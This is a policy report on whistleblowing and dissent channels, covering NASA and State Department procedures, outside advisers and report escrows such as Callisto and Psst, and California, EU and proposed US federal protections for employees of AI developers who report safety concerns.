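In January 2003, a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit to judge the damage, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

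NASA's (2013) case study of the failed requests lists emails that managers never answered, unclear requests, and heated arguments that nobody followed up. It also raises the possibility that the engineers should have filed a "chit", a form that would have required an official response. Without one, nobody had a clear duty to answer their concerns.

NASA's present procedure creates that duty. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their views of the risk and the points in dispute. A manager then decides, and the dissenter can appeal to the next level. A mild preference is not enough, and an earlier set of NASA training slides, *Dissenting Opinion Process*, rules out "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it".

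Senior engineers called technical authorities guide the dissenter through the process. After the accident, the investigation board recommended that such engineers have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule, and that NASA headquarters fund them directly. NASA adopted a modified version, in which the engineers have separate funding and report outside the project's management.

NASA usually puts a disputed decision on hold. According to POGO, a manager may go ahead anyway, but must acknowledge the dissent and accept responsibility for the risk. This exception stops a minor complaint from delaying a whole programme, and it leaves a named manager answerable if the dissenter was right.

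Two dissent cases that a NASA safety manager helped with took four to seven months. NASA says dissents have often led to improvements, but it keeps no central record, so outsiders can't check how often. Its policy forbids retaliation but names no penalty.

NASA also has an anonymous system for reporting safety hazards. Workers mail a report to a contractor, who removes identifying details before passing it on. Investigators may not try to identify the author, and must leave the case if they accidentally learn who it is. Workers used this system at least 808 times in 33 years.

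### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department set up its Dissent Channel during the Vietnam War, partly to give staff an alternative to leaking. Messages go to the Policy Planning Staff, which must pass copies to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. Under the department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), anyone who punishes an author, or reveals the author's name or message to people not entitled to know, may face discipline.

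Staff have also used the channel for joint statements. In 2016, 51 people signed a message criticising US policy on Syria, and someone leaked it to the press. The Secretary of State, John Kerry, met several of its authors. POGO treats the meeting as an exception, since many dissenters receive a reply that only restates the policy. The publicity may have helped them get the meeting, but the Obama administration did not order the strikes they wanted on the Syrian government.

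In early 2017, more than 1,000 employees signed a message opposing President Trump's first travel ban, which applied to several Muslim-majority countries. The message also leaked, and the White House press secretary, Sean Spicer, said that the signers "should either get with the program or they can go". The main author, Bethany Milton, told POGO that nobody had retaliated against her, but that she believed one other person had suffered for taking part.

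The large number of signers made it hard to punish everyone but almost impossible to keep the text secret. Berndt and Holzer argue in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that leaks turn a policy tool into a political weapon and make authors less candid. But if a message stays secret and officials ignore it, the public may not learn of it for decades. A diplomat who criticised US policy on Cyprus in the 1970s waited more than 30 years for the department to release his memo.

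Investigators have confirmed retaliation against users of the channel. In 1994, the US ambassador to Ireland, Jean Kennedy Smith, retaliated against two subordinates who had used it to oppose her. She received a formal reprimand and kept her post.

It is harder to tell how often the channel changes policy. The Congressional Research Service (2017) concluded from the few public messages that this may be rare. Berndt and Holzer say that messages often feed into policy discussions and have led to new policies. They know more about the 404 messages in the department's archives, but Berndt works for the department, Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent examples remain classified.

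In March 2025, ten officers used the channel to oppose the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026). The government dismantled the agency anyway. The State Department's *Post Organization* (2026), a chapter of its staff manual, still promises that people can use the channel "without fear of pressure or penalty".

By contrast, some diplomats told their union, AFSA, that their reports had to match Washington's political views, in a survey with 1,061 responses (*Trust is Gone*, 2026). Unhappy members may have been more likely to respond, and the complaints were about ordinary reporting. But people who are afraid to send an unwelcome report will probably also be afraid to send a formal dissent.

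### Do AI developers have anything similar?

There is no public evidence that any frontier AI developer has an ombudsperson. For its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked companies who could receive reports under their policies and offered "Ombudsperson" as an answer. Three companies, apparently OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, answered the question, and none chose that option. Anthropic seems to have left the question blank. OpenAI's newer policy sends safety concerns to its Compliance team.

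No developer is publicly known to have a procedure like the NRC's either, with an expert panel, a reasoned decision and an appeal. OpenAI's review of safety concerns covers similar disagreements, but OpenAI promises the employee only a message when the review ends. Google DeepMind appears to have told the institute that it acknowledges reports within seven days and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may go to its leaders or to a regulator. Outsiders can't check this against Google's internal policies, which are unpublished.

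A developer that wanted such a procedure could borrow from several agencies. The NRC's old target of 135 business days is about six months, long enough for a company to release a model and its successor. NASA's rule on disputed decisions would suit a model release better, because managers would have to wait or accept the risk under their own names. At the Department of Energy, an official who wants to depart from a review panel's recommendations needs a superior's approval. In the Food and Drug Administration's drug centre, an ombudsman can approve sending an urgent dispute straight to a panel, so ombudspersons and formal dissent procedures can work together.

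### Who would appoint and pay the officer?

There seems to be no detailed public proposal for an ombudsperson at a frontier AI developer. The 2024 Right to Warn letter called instead for an anonymous process that would also reach people outside the company.

Under the profession's usual model, the company would appoint and pay the officer, and senior managers would approve the office's charter. The obvious objection is that an officer who depends on the company for a salary is not independent of it. This matters much more when the officer has to tell the chief executive that six testers have complained about the same launch than when the officer is only explaining an employee's options.

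The Columbia board's solution was to take control of the engineers' funding away from the managers whose decisions those engineers would question. At an AI company, the chief executive may want the launch as much as the project manager does, so an ombudsperson's funding would have to be controlled from above the chief executive. The company's board could appoint the ombudsperson for a fixed term, set the budget in advance and allow only itself to dismiss them. However, most of OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days of dismissing Altman in 2023, so a board's backing may not last.

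Several developers could instead pay for an ombudsperson through a shared fund, so that no single company could cut off the money. But they would all have an interest in choosing someone who rarely caused trouble, and employees might trust that person no more than an officer on their own company's payroll.

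## Outside advisers and information escrow

Employees who don't trust an investigator or ombudsperson paid by the company can take a concern to an outside organisation. AIWI, the whistleblower organisation that assesses developers' reporting policies, runs a service called Third Opinion for people who aren't sure how serious their concern is. Psst, a non-profit with its own lawyers, can hold an employee's report until someone else submits a similar one.

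### How Third Opinion answers a question

AIWI was still called OAISIS when it opened the service. OAISIS's *Third Opinion Launches To Help AI Professionals Evaluate Concerning Developments* (2024) gives the launch date as 12 December 2024. If Leila, the tester who thinks her team cut short a hacking test, used the service, the steps in AIWI's *Third Opinion* would go like this:

1. Leila writes a question that contains no confidential information and does not identify her or her employer.
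2. On her own computer, she opens Tor Browser, which hides where her connection comes from. She submits the question through GlobaLeaks, software that newsrooms also use to receive tips.
3. She receives a code for logging back in. AIWI has no email address for her, so she has to check for messages every day or two.
4. AIWI's staff arrange an anonymous call, with no camera and no real name, to refine the question and discuss which experts to ask. Leila can suggest people, and can refuse to let experts see the question unless she knows who they are.
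5. AIWI approaches the experts, who must accept confidentiality terms before they see the question.
6. The answers arrive through the same tool, sometimes after several weeks, and Leila can send follow-up questions.
7. She decides what to do next. AIWI can refer her to an organisation with lawyers, and it deletes the conversation after 21 days of inactivity.

AIWI illustrates the fourth step with Tom, an imaginary employee whose company doesn't publish its model tests. Tom first asks whether his lab should publish them. AIWI helps him ask instead when any lab should publish its tests and what other labs have done. An expert can answer both questions without knowing anything about Tom's company, and Tom can compare the answers with what he has seen. Leila could similarly ask how long a hacking test should run and which early results would justify stopping it.

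AIWI's advice to make questions as specific as possible conflicts with its advice to imagine a knowledgeable teammate reading them. If Leila's team stopped the test for an unusual reason, an expert would want to know it, but a teammate would recognise it immediately.

The service works well for insiders who doubt their own concerns. Leila can find out whether her worry is naive without confiding in a colleague or emailing a well-known researcher who may know her manager. If the experts think the test was long enough, she can drop the matter, and her company avoids a false alarm. If they don't, she can go back to her manager with better arguments.

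It does much less for someone who is already sure. The experts answer a general question, so they can't confirm that anything happened at Leila's company, and their opinion would not prove it to a regulator. AIWI doesn't act on a question without the person's consent, so by default nobody in government or the press hears of it. Asking a question also gives Leila no legal protection, and several weeks may be too long to wait if the launch is next Tuesday.

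AIWI's description of the service includes no usage figures, so it is unclear whether it has answered three questions or three hundred.

### How information escrow works

Leila can't learn from advice alone whether a colleague has the same worry, but in principle she could find out through an information escrow. She gives a third party a sealed report and a rule for opening it, such as "only if someone else reports the same problem". Depositors can't see each other's reports, so matching reports count as independent allegations unless the depositors planned them together.

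Ayres and Unkovic simulated an escrow at a university where some professors harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow. Adding one raised the average chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27.3% to 31.2%. When they assumed 70% instead, the escrow slightly lowered the chance, from 94.6% to 93.8%. An escrow attracts some people who would have stayed silent, but also some who would have complained openly and whose reports may stay sealed forever.

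The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size. In the simulation's first case, nearly 75% of deposits stayed sealed for lack of a match when the rule required two reports, and 97% when it required three.

Many AI employees are afraid to complain openly, which is a reason to use an escrow. But the simulated escrow made an investigation less likely for professors who had harassed only one student. The same drawback applies to a safety problem that only one tester has seen.

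### Callisto and the two-point lock

Callisto, an American non-profit, built an escrow for survivors of sexual assault. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that 13 universities with more than 100,000 students had adopted it. Survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report an assault as those who did not, and the average delay before reporting fell from 11 months to four. The first comparison probably overstates Callisto's effect, since people who look for a reporting website are already more likely to report.

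Callisto later stopped relying on universities, which often put their reputations ahead of survivors. Since October 2023 it has accepted anyone with a US university email address, according to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026).

*Callisto* (Rajan, Qin and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that matches reports without reading them. A survivor enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a phone number. Her computer and a Callisto server together turn the number into a secret code. The same number always produces the same code, but the server never sees the number.

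The code defines a line on a graph, and each survivor's deposit contains one point on it. The key that unlocks the reports is the height where the line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the first survivor's point is 2 across and 13 up. Countless lines pass through that point, so the key can't be worked out from it. A second survivor then names the same man, and her point is 5 across and 22 up. Only one line passes through both points. It rises 9 over 3 steps, or 3 per step, so it crosses the axis at 13 − (2 × 3) = 7, which is the key. The real system uses numbers far too large to guess.

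Even after a match, only a lawyer from outside Callisto can read the two accounts. The lawyer contacts each survivor separately, and the survivors decide whether to meet, report the man together or do nothing.

### How Psst adapted the idea

Psst opened its escrow, the Safe, to technology and government workers in January 2025. Psst gives a depositor three choices:

- Keep the report encrypted unless it matches another, then speak to a lawyer.
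- Send it to Psst's lawyers immediately.
- Store it privately with a date stamp, in case it is useful later.

According to TIME, depositors choose their industry, employer and type of concern from drop-down lists, and Psst's lawyers look for matches. The lawyers put two matching depositors in touch only if both agree. The pair can then discuss what they know and perhaps start a lawsuit. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Psst may also take the story to a journalist it trusts.

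Ayres and Unkovic preferred a stricter rule, in which the escrow automatically forwards matched reports to the authorities. This discourages people from depositing a report just to find out who else has complained. Psst's rule is probably better for someone who could lose their job and equity, but under it a match may not lead to any action.

Psst's encryption keeps outsiders from reading deposits, but one of its lawyers holds the key. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder, told TIME she hoped to automate the matching "so that even I don't see it unless there's a match". That implies a Psst lawyer could read deposits before a match in the version that opened in 2025.

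The Harvard laboratory that built Psst's employment checks also designed a fix for this. Trapp explains that the employee's device would encrypt the report, split it into fragments and send them to servers run by different organisations. The servers would release their fragments only when enough matching reports had arrived. The Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* describes the system as a prototype and defines a match as two reports with the same company and issue, such as "AI safety".

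That label is so broad that two OpenAI employees could both choose it when one was worried about a hacking test and the other about children using a chatbot. Narrower labels would avoid such false matches but miss real ones when two people described the same problem differently.

GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees, and found at least one match. Most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. One depositor was Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, who later sued Meta for allegedly ignoring serious security flaws. Psst helped him find an employment lawyer. So far, Psst's lawyers seem to have been more useful than its matching.

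### Three employees with parts of one story

Suppose an information escrow opens when two reports match, and three people at an AI developer each know something about a new model's hacking test. Omar knows that managers cut the test from ten days to three. Ines ran it and saw that the model was still solving harder problems when the test ended. Tess saw a manager delete the word "incomplete" from a summary for the board.

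Omar deposits a report on 2 March, and nothing happens. Ines deposits hers on 20 March and chooses the same company and issue. The lawyers contact them separately, and both agree to talk. Together they can show that the company ended the test a week early, while the model was still improving. Tess deposits her report in April, adding that the board received a misleading summary. If the rule had required three reports, the lawyers would have gotten the full story all at once, but not until April.

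Omar didn't have to be the first person his employer saw complain. If nobody else had come forward, his managers would not have learned about his complaint.

To see how much this might help, suppose each person who knows about the problem decides independently, with a 10% chance of complaining openly and a 50% chance of making a deposit. These figures are invented.

| People who know | Chance of at least one open complaint | Chance of at least two deposits |
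|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 81% |

With three people, the escrow nearly doubles the chance that someone outside their team hears about the test. But employees have to trust it enough to use it. If each had only a one in three chance of making a deposit, the chance of at least two deposits would be 26%, about the same as for an open complaint.

Two people are also a small group to take on an employer. Arun and colleagues argue that one or two supporters may be little better than none, and suggest thresholds of 50 or more for some accusations. Their system lets each depositor choose the threshold. A threshold of 50 could work for a complaint about a contract everyone signed, but if only six people saw the hacking test, it would keep Omar's report sealed forever.

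### When nobody else deposits, or the danger can't wait

If Ines and Tess never use the escrow, Omar hears nothing. He may wrongly conclude that they aren't worried, when they may never have heard of Psst. Under Ayres and Unkovic's proposal, he could turn his deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time. He would have a dated account from soon after the events, which is better evidence than his memory a year later.

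Waiting is a bigger problem when a launch is close. If there is a 10% chance each week that a second employee makes a deposit, and the launch is a week away, there is a 90% chance that Omar's report will still be sealed when the model comes out. An escrow therefore works much better for reporting a pattern of shortened tests than for reporting one dangerous release. Omar should send an urgent concern straight to Psst's lawyers. An escrow could also let depositors set a date on which lawyers would read their report even without a match.

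### A false deposit from the company

A company could make a false deposit to find out whether anyone had complained. If its investigator chose the company's name and "AI safety", and a lawyer then told them about a match, the investigator would know that at least one employee had reported something. Requiring proof of employment wouldn't stop this, since the investigator works there.

Callisto has already had this problem. According to Arrieta and Crivellini Eger, assailants often enter their own social media details, so Callisto's lawyers check each report before putting anyone in touch. Psst's lawyers could likewise question both depositors before telling either about the match. But this might not catch a well-briefed investigator, who might know more about the test than Omar does.

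Arun and colleagues say that every escrow is open to such probes. Their remedy is to tie each deposit to a verified identity, which the authorities learn if the report matches. This would deter a company investigator who feared exposure, but it would also deter an employee who wanted to stay anonymous after a match. Ayres and Unkovic suggest the milder deterrent of barring withdrawals for a year or two after a deposit.

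Hostile users can also damage an escrow without learning anything from it. Some people uploaded terabytes of data to Callisto to raise its costs, so it no longer accepts attachments. A similar ban would be a serious loss for AI employees, whose best evidence may be a test log.

### Subpoenas and break-ins

Third Opinion can delete a conversation after three weeks, but an escrow may have to keep a report for years. During that time a hacker could steal it, or a company could ask a court for it.

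Callisto's designers gave its staff no key that opens survivors' reports, because they reasoned that a court could order the organisation to use any key its staff held. The outside lawyers do hold keys, but attorney-client privilege should protect what they read. Psst's first version relied more on privilege, because its own lawyer held the key. TIME notes that an opponent could sue to get the key, and that privilege only protects against people who respect the law.

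Someone who broke into Psst's storage would find encrypted reports. But the Safe runs in a web browser, so depositors also have to trust the server that delivers the page. For this reason, TIME considers it slightly less secure than the messaging app Signal. The Harvard design would protect reports better, since a thief would have to break into several organisations' servers and would still need the recipient's key.

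### What a lawyer adds

Attorney-client privilege generally stops a court from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they told each other in confidence to get legal advice. Because privilege depends on that purpose, anyone who asks Psst to contact them, immediately or after a match, has to confirm that they want legal advice. Someone who only stores a report privately doesn't confirm this, so it may be harder to claim privilege for that report.

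AIWI can't offer the same protection. Its *Contact Hub* warns people seeking a referral not to describe their concern, because the conversation is not privileged and could be disclosed in court. An employee who still has a concern after using Third Opinion can ask AIWI to find a lawyer and help with the fees. Where the law allows, AIWI also introduces the new legal team to the experts who answered the employee's question, which is useful because most whistleblower organisations have no AI specialists.

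Attorney-client privilege covers what a client and lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts. If Omar tells his lawyer that managers cut the test short, the company normally can't obtain the lawyer's notes, but a court could still ask Omar under oath when the test ended. He could also lose the protection by repeating the conversation to a friend.

A lawyer can report for a client without naming them. Omar's lawyer could check his employment papers, remove details that point to him and send the report to the board or a regulator. The recipient would have good reason to believe the client was real, because a lawyer who invented one would risk their licence. The lawyer could also relay questions and answers, whereas most people who use anonymous hotlines never log in again.

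Lawrence Lessig advised signers of the Right to Warn letter, and Stephen Kohn's firm reported OpenAI's contracts on behalf of unnamed clients. A lawyer's letter can leave out the client's name, but if only three people knew about the shortened test, the company would have only three suspects. The lawyer also can't vouch for Omar's technical judgement.

### What an insider may lawfully tell an adviser

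Third Opinion avoids most legal trouble by refusing confidential information, and AIWI tells its experts never to advise anyone to break a contract. A lawyer usually needs to know more than Third Opinion accepts. The immunity in US trade-secret law may not cover Omar if he thinks the short test was dangerous but legal. It also would not cover sending the test results to an outside AI researcher, because the researcher is neither a lawyer nor an official.

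The lawyer therefore starts by working out whether anyone may have broken a law. AIWI argues that this happens more often than insiders think. For example, weak safeguards could create liability under computer-crime laws, and the securities regulator could take an interest in a large gap between what a company says publicly and what it knows internally. In the example, Tess may have the strongest legal case, particularly if investors received the same misleading summary as the board.

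Omar should talk to a lawyer before copying any files. He can describe a document from memory, and the lawyer can tell him whether taking a copy would be lawful. Emails between managers and the company's lawyer need special care because the company may have a claim to privilege over them. If the test was part of a classified military project, Omar can't describe the classified parts even to his own lawyer unless the lawyer has clearance and permission to hear them.

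## Anonymous reporting under California, EU and US federal law

AI companies can change their reporting policies, so the protection these policies give employees may not last. California now requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, and the European Union has opened its own. Members of Congress have proposed federal protection for people who report, but no new anonymous channel.

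### Who must offer an anonymous line in California

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, Anthropic supported the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. The statute forbids all frontier developers to retaliate, but requires only large ones to run an anonymous internal reporting process.

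In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer. The list depended on what outsiders knew about each company's training runs, so it may have missed some developers, and it has probably grown since.

The process is for "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury, and a theft of model weights that causes damage. Leila, the tester who thinks her team cut short a hacking test, almost certainly qualifies. A security engineer who guards the weights may qualify too, but an advertising engineer who overhears the testers probably doesn't. SB 53 leaves out contractors, although the institute notes that developers often hire them to attack and evaluate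 models.

If Leila uses the process, the statute sets these rules:

1. She may report anonymously if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53's transparency rules.
2. The company must update her every month on its investigation and on any action it has taken.
3. At least once a quarter, the company must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

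The company can't send monthly updates to someone it can't identify without something like a web inbox. A quarterly deadline is also slow for a model launch, since a report made in early January might not reach the directors until the end of March.

SB 53 requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the word, so a company's own lawyers could run the process. The law also does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify a report's author. The institute warns that restricting the process to covered employees would make the author easier to find. If only 60 of a company's 3,000 employees can use it, the company knows the author is one of those 60 even before reading the report.

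### Which dangers count as catastrophic

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
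- carries out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a tester finds that a model about to go on sale gives expert instructions, unavailable elsewhere, for making a nerve agent, and that its safeguards often fail. This concern meets the threshold because one attack in a crowded station could kill hundreds of people.

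Now suppose a colleague finds that the company's chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves, and estimates that 200 of them will die over the next year. This concern doesn't meet the threshold, because the deaths would happen in separate incidents and the chatbot would not be doing any of the three things on the list.

The risk Leila is concerned about may qualify if she thinks the model might attack a power grid by itself, but it does not if she thinks criminals would direct the attack, however much damage they could do. A test of the model's hacking skill may not show which is more likely.

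The institute calls the 50-person threshold unprecedented and points out that New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. It worries that employees will stay silent because they can't calculate how many people a new technology might hurt. California's law allows for honest mistakes, since an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists.

Leila may also be able to avoid the threshold. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If her company promised a ten-day test in its framework and managers stopped the test after three days, the company broke the law. California's general whistleblower statute then protects any employee who reports the breach to the government or to someone at the company with authority to correct it. It also protects an employee who reports that the company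 made a materially false public statement about these risks.

This makes SB 53 much more useful than its threshold suggests. But as with Anthropic's own reporting policy, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. Bullock and Arnold raised a similar problem before the law passed, arguing that protecting reports of danger only when a company had violated its own policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones.

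### What happens if the company retaliates

An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that their report was probably a contributing factor in the company's decision to punish them. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover lawyers' fees.

A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company while the case continues. When deciding, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order.

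The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million each. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes, so a lawsuit by the employee is a much stronger deterrent than the retaliation fine.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous line, but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. If Leila reports in good faith but has badly misread the results, and her manager finds out who she is, she may have no claim.

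Covered employees can instead report to California's attorney general, who runs a whistleblower hotline, or to a federal authority. SB 53 exempts these employees' reports from the state's public-records law, but it does not require the attorney general to accept anonymous reports or keep a reporter's name confidential. The institute also finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, so even a report that proves a danger is real might not stop a launch.

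### The European AI Office's inbox

The European Commission opened its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI Act. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the tool is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models, or of certain other AI systems that the office supervises. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, a much wider group than SB 53 covers.

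The reporter can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out their name. They can then use a secure inbox to follow the report's progress and answer the office's questions anonymously. The Commission says encryption protects the reports, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). The office says it has internal procedures to protect reporters' identities.

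Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, explains that the tool covers possible breaches of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and high-risk systems. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents from a general-purpose model's provider, evaluate the model and impose fines. The office can therefore do more with a good report than California's attorney general can with a report of a danger that breaks no law. Members of the public can use a separate tool, the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, but it requires their names and contact details.

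The Commission's whistleblower tool for the AI Act opened about eight months before the main legal protection was due to start. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) says the EU's Whistleblower Directive would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Pingen notes that EU law already protected some reports about product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. Until August 2026, anonymity was the main safeguard for people reporting on other subjects.

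The directive also protects people who report anonymously and whose employers later identify them. Unlike SB 53, it also protects family members. That would be valuable in San Francisco, where both partners in a couple often work in AI, but the directive probably wouldn't help many people there. Although an OpenAI engineer in the city appears eligible to use the EU tool, California and US law would normally govern the dispute if OpenAI dismissed them.

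Neither California nor the Commission appears to have published how many people have used these channels. California's attorney general must start producing annual reports with anonymised totals on 1 January 2027. The Commission's page about its tool has no usage figures.

### What the federal bill would protect

No U.S. federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI company employees. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former employees and independent contractors. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties.

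The bill covers reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, and failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could report to their managers, a regulator, law enforcement or any member of Congress, and would need only a reasonable belief that they were right.

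The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not interpreted the phrase as requiring a catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI considers this standard the bill's most important feature because an employee would not have to identify a law that had been broken. The table compares how SB 53 and the federal bill would probably treat four concerns.

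| Concern | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent | Protects covered employees | Protects employees and contractors if the company has not responded appropriately |
| A chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves | Not a catastrophic risk | Probably protects them, on the same condition |
| A company skips a test that its published framework promised | Protects any employee, together with the state's general law | Protects them only if the company also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed |
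| Weak security could let a foreign government steal a model | Protects them only if the lapse breaks a law or creates a catastrophic risk | Protects employees and contractors |

An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court and request a jury trial. This option is valuable because the department's investigations can be slow. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the investigation of one Boeing whistleblower's complaint took nearly four years.

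Under the bill, an employee who won their case would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. But the bill would not require companies or the government to open an anonymous line, so employees would still depend on existing channels.

### Where the proposals stand

The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows no later action as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes almost every year. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's version had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Neither step guaranteed that the amendment would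 reach the final law.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. Trahan's office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the bill would turn leading state laws on transparency, auditing and retaliation into national standards. The bill was still a discussion draft when DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) appeared that month.

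None of the three proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

The House draft could also weaken protection in some states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a clause that would restrict state AI laws for three years, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Before the draft existed, whistleblower groups warned in a December 2025 letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) that overriding state laws would remove important protections. Whether their warning applies to the draft depends on which state laws it displaces and how strong its replacements are.

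### Gaps that AIWI found in the federal bill

AIWI and the research group CARMA support the bill but want Congress to change it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Leila would have to show both that the model was dangerous and that her company had handled the danger badly. Her managers could order one more hour of testing and argue that they had responded. I think this objection is right, because employees would have to guess how a court would judge a response they might know little about.

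The bill also omits violations of state law, so a breach of SB 53 would not count by itself, even though states have passed most of the new rules on AI. Researchers at independent organisations that test models before release may see a company misreport their results, but the bill doesn't cover them because the company doesn't employ or pay them.

Congress has corrected a similar problem before. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints under a 2002 law on corporate fraud, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries.

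Double pay could be much less generous than it sounds if courts leave out equity. Suppose an engineer earns $560,000 a year, half of it in equity, and loses a year's pay after an unlawful dismissal. Doubling only her salary would give her $560,000, the amount she lost, while doubling her salary and equity would give her $1.12 million. Gitau and colleagues say courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity, and they want the bill to mention it explicitly.

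Their proposal would also protect foreign employees whose visas depend on their employer. An employee with a credible claim of retaliation could stay and work in the United States for up to two years, with extensions while the complaint was pending.

The bill would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still write one, and an employee who didn't know it was unenforceable might be frightened by it. US securities rules already bar companies from using such agreements to impede reports to the SEC, and Sayidali and colleagues mention a case that ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting.

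Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill explicitly protects an employee who goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure, except of classified information, when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. Their proposal resembles the most disputed demand in the Right to Warn letter and would probably face the same objections.

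### Trade secrets and security

The most common objection to these laws is that they would help employees give away trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues, who support the federal bill, reply that an employee can often report a dangerous test result without explaining how the company trained the model. If a trade secret is needed as evidence, the employee can give it privately to officials, who are not competitors. They also say that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets, but this point is weaker because AI companies have had few whistleblowers and current law discourages them from sharing much.

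Security is a more serious concern, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards could help an attacker. The federal bill would protect an employee who sent such a report to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, but it contains no rules for storing or sharing the report.

Congress could reduce this danger without narrowing the protection. Bullock and Arnold suggested that California create a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for handling sensitive information. SB 53 adopts part of this approach by requiring California officials to strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they pass a covered employee's report to other agencies.

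### Why anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove

An employee who wants a legal remedy for retaliation usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected she made the report, because otherwise the report couldn't have been the reason she was punished. The federal bill would forbid punishment "because of" a report, and SB 53 requires the report to have contributed to the punishment.

Suppose Leila reports anonymously on 3 March, and the company dismisses her on 20 April, citing poor performance. She first has to prove that she wrote the report, which she can do if she kept a copy and the code that opens the reporting inbox. She then needs evidence that someone involved in her dismissal suspected her of writing it. An email asking who had talked to Compliance would help, as would a record of a manager checking who had opened the test results. The company holds most of this evidence,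 and she may see it only if a court orders the company to produce it.

If nobody suspected an anonymous whistleblower, anonymity has protected her from retaliation and she doesn't need a legal remedy for it. If her manager accused her in writing, she has good evidence that the manager suspected her. Retaliation is hardest to prove if the manager guessed correctly, told nobody and gave her a bad performance review.

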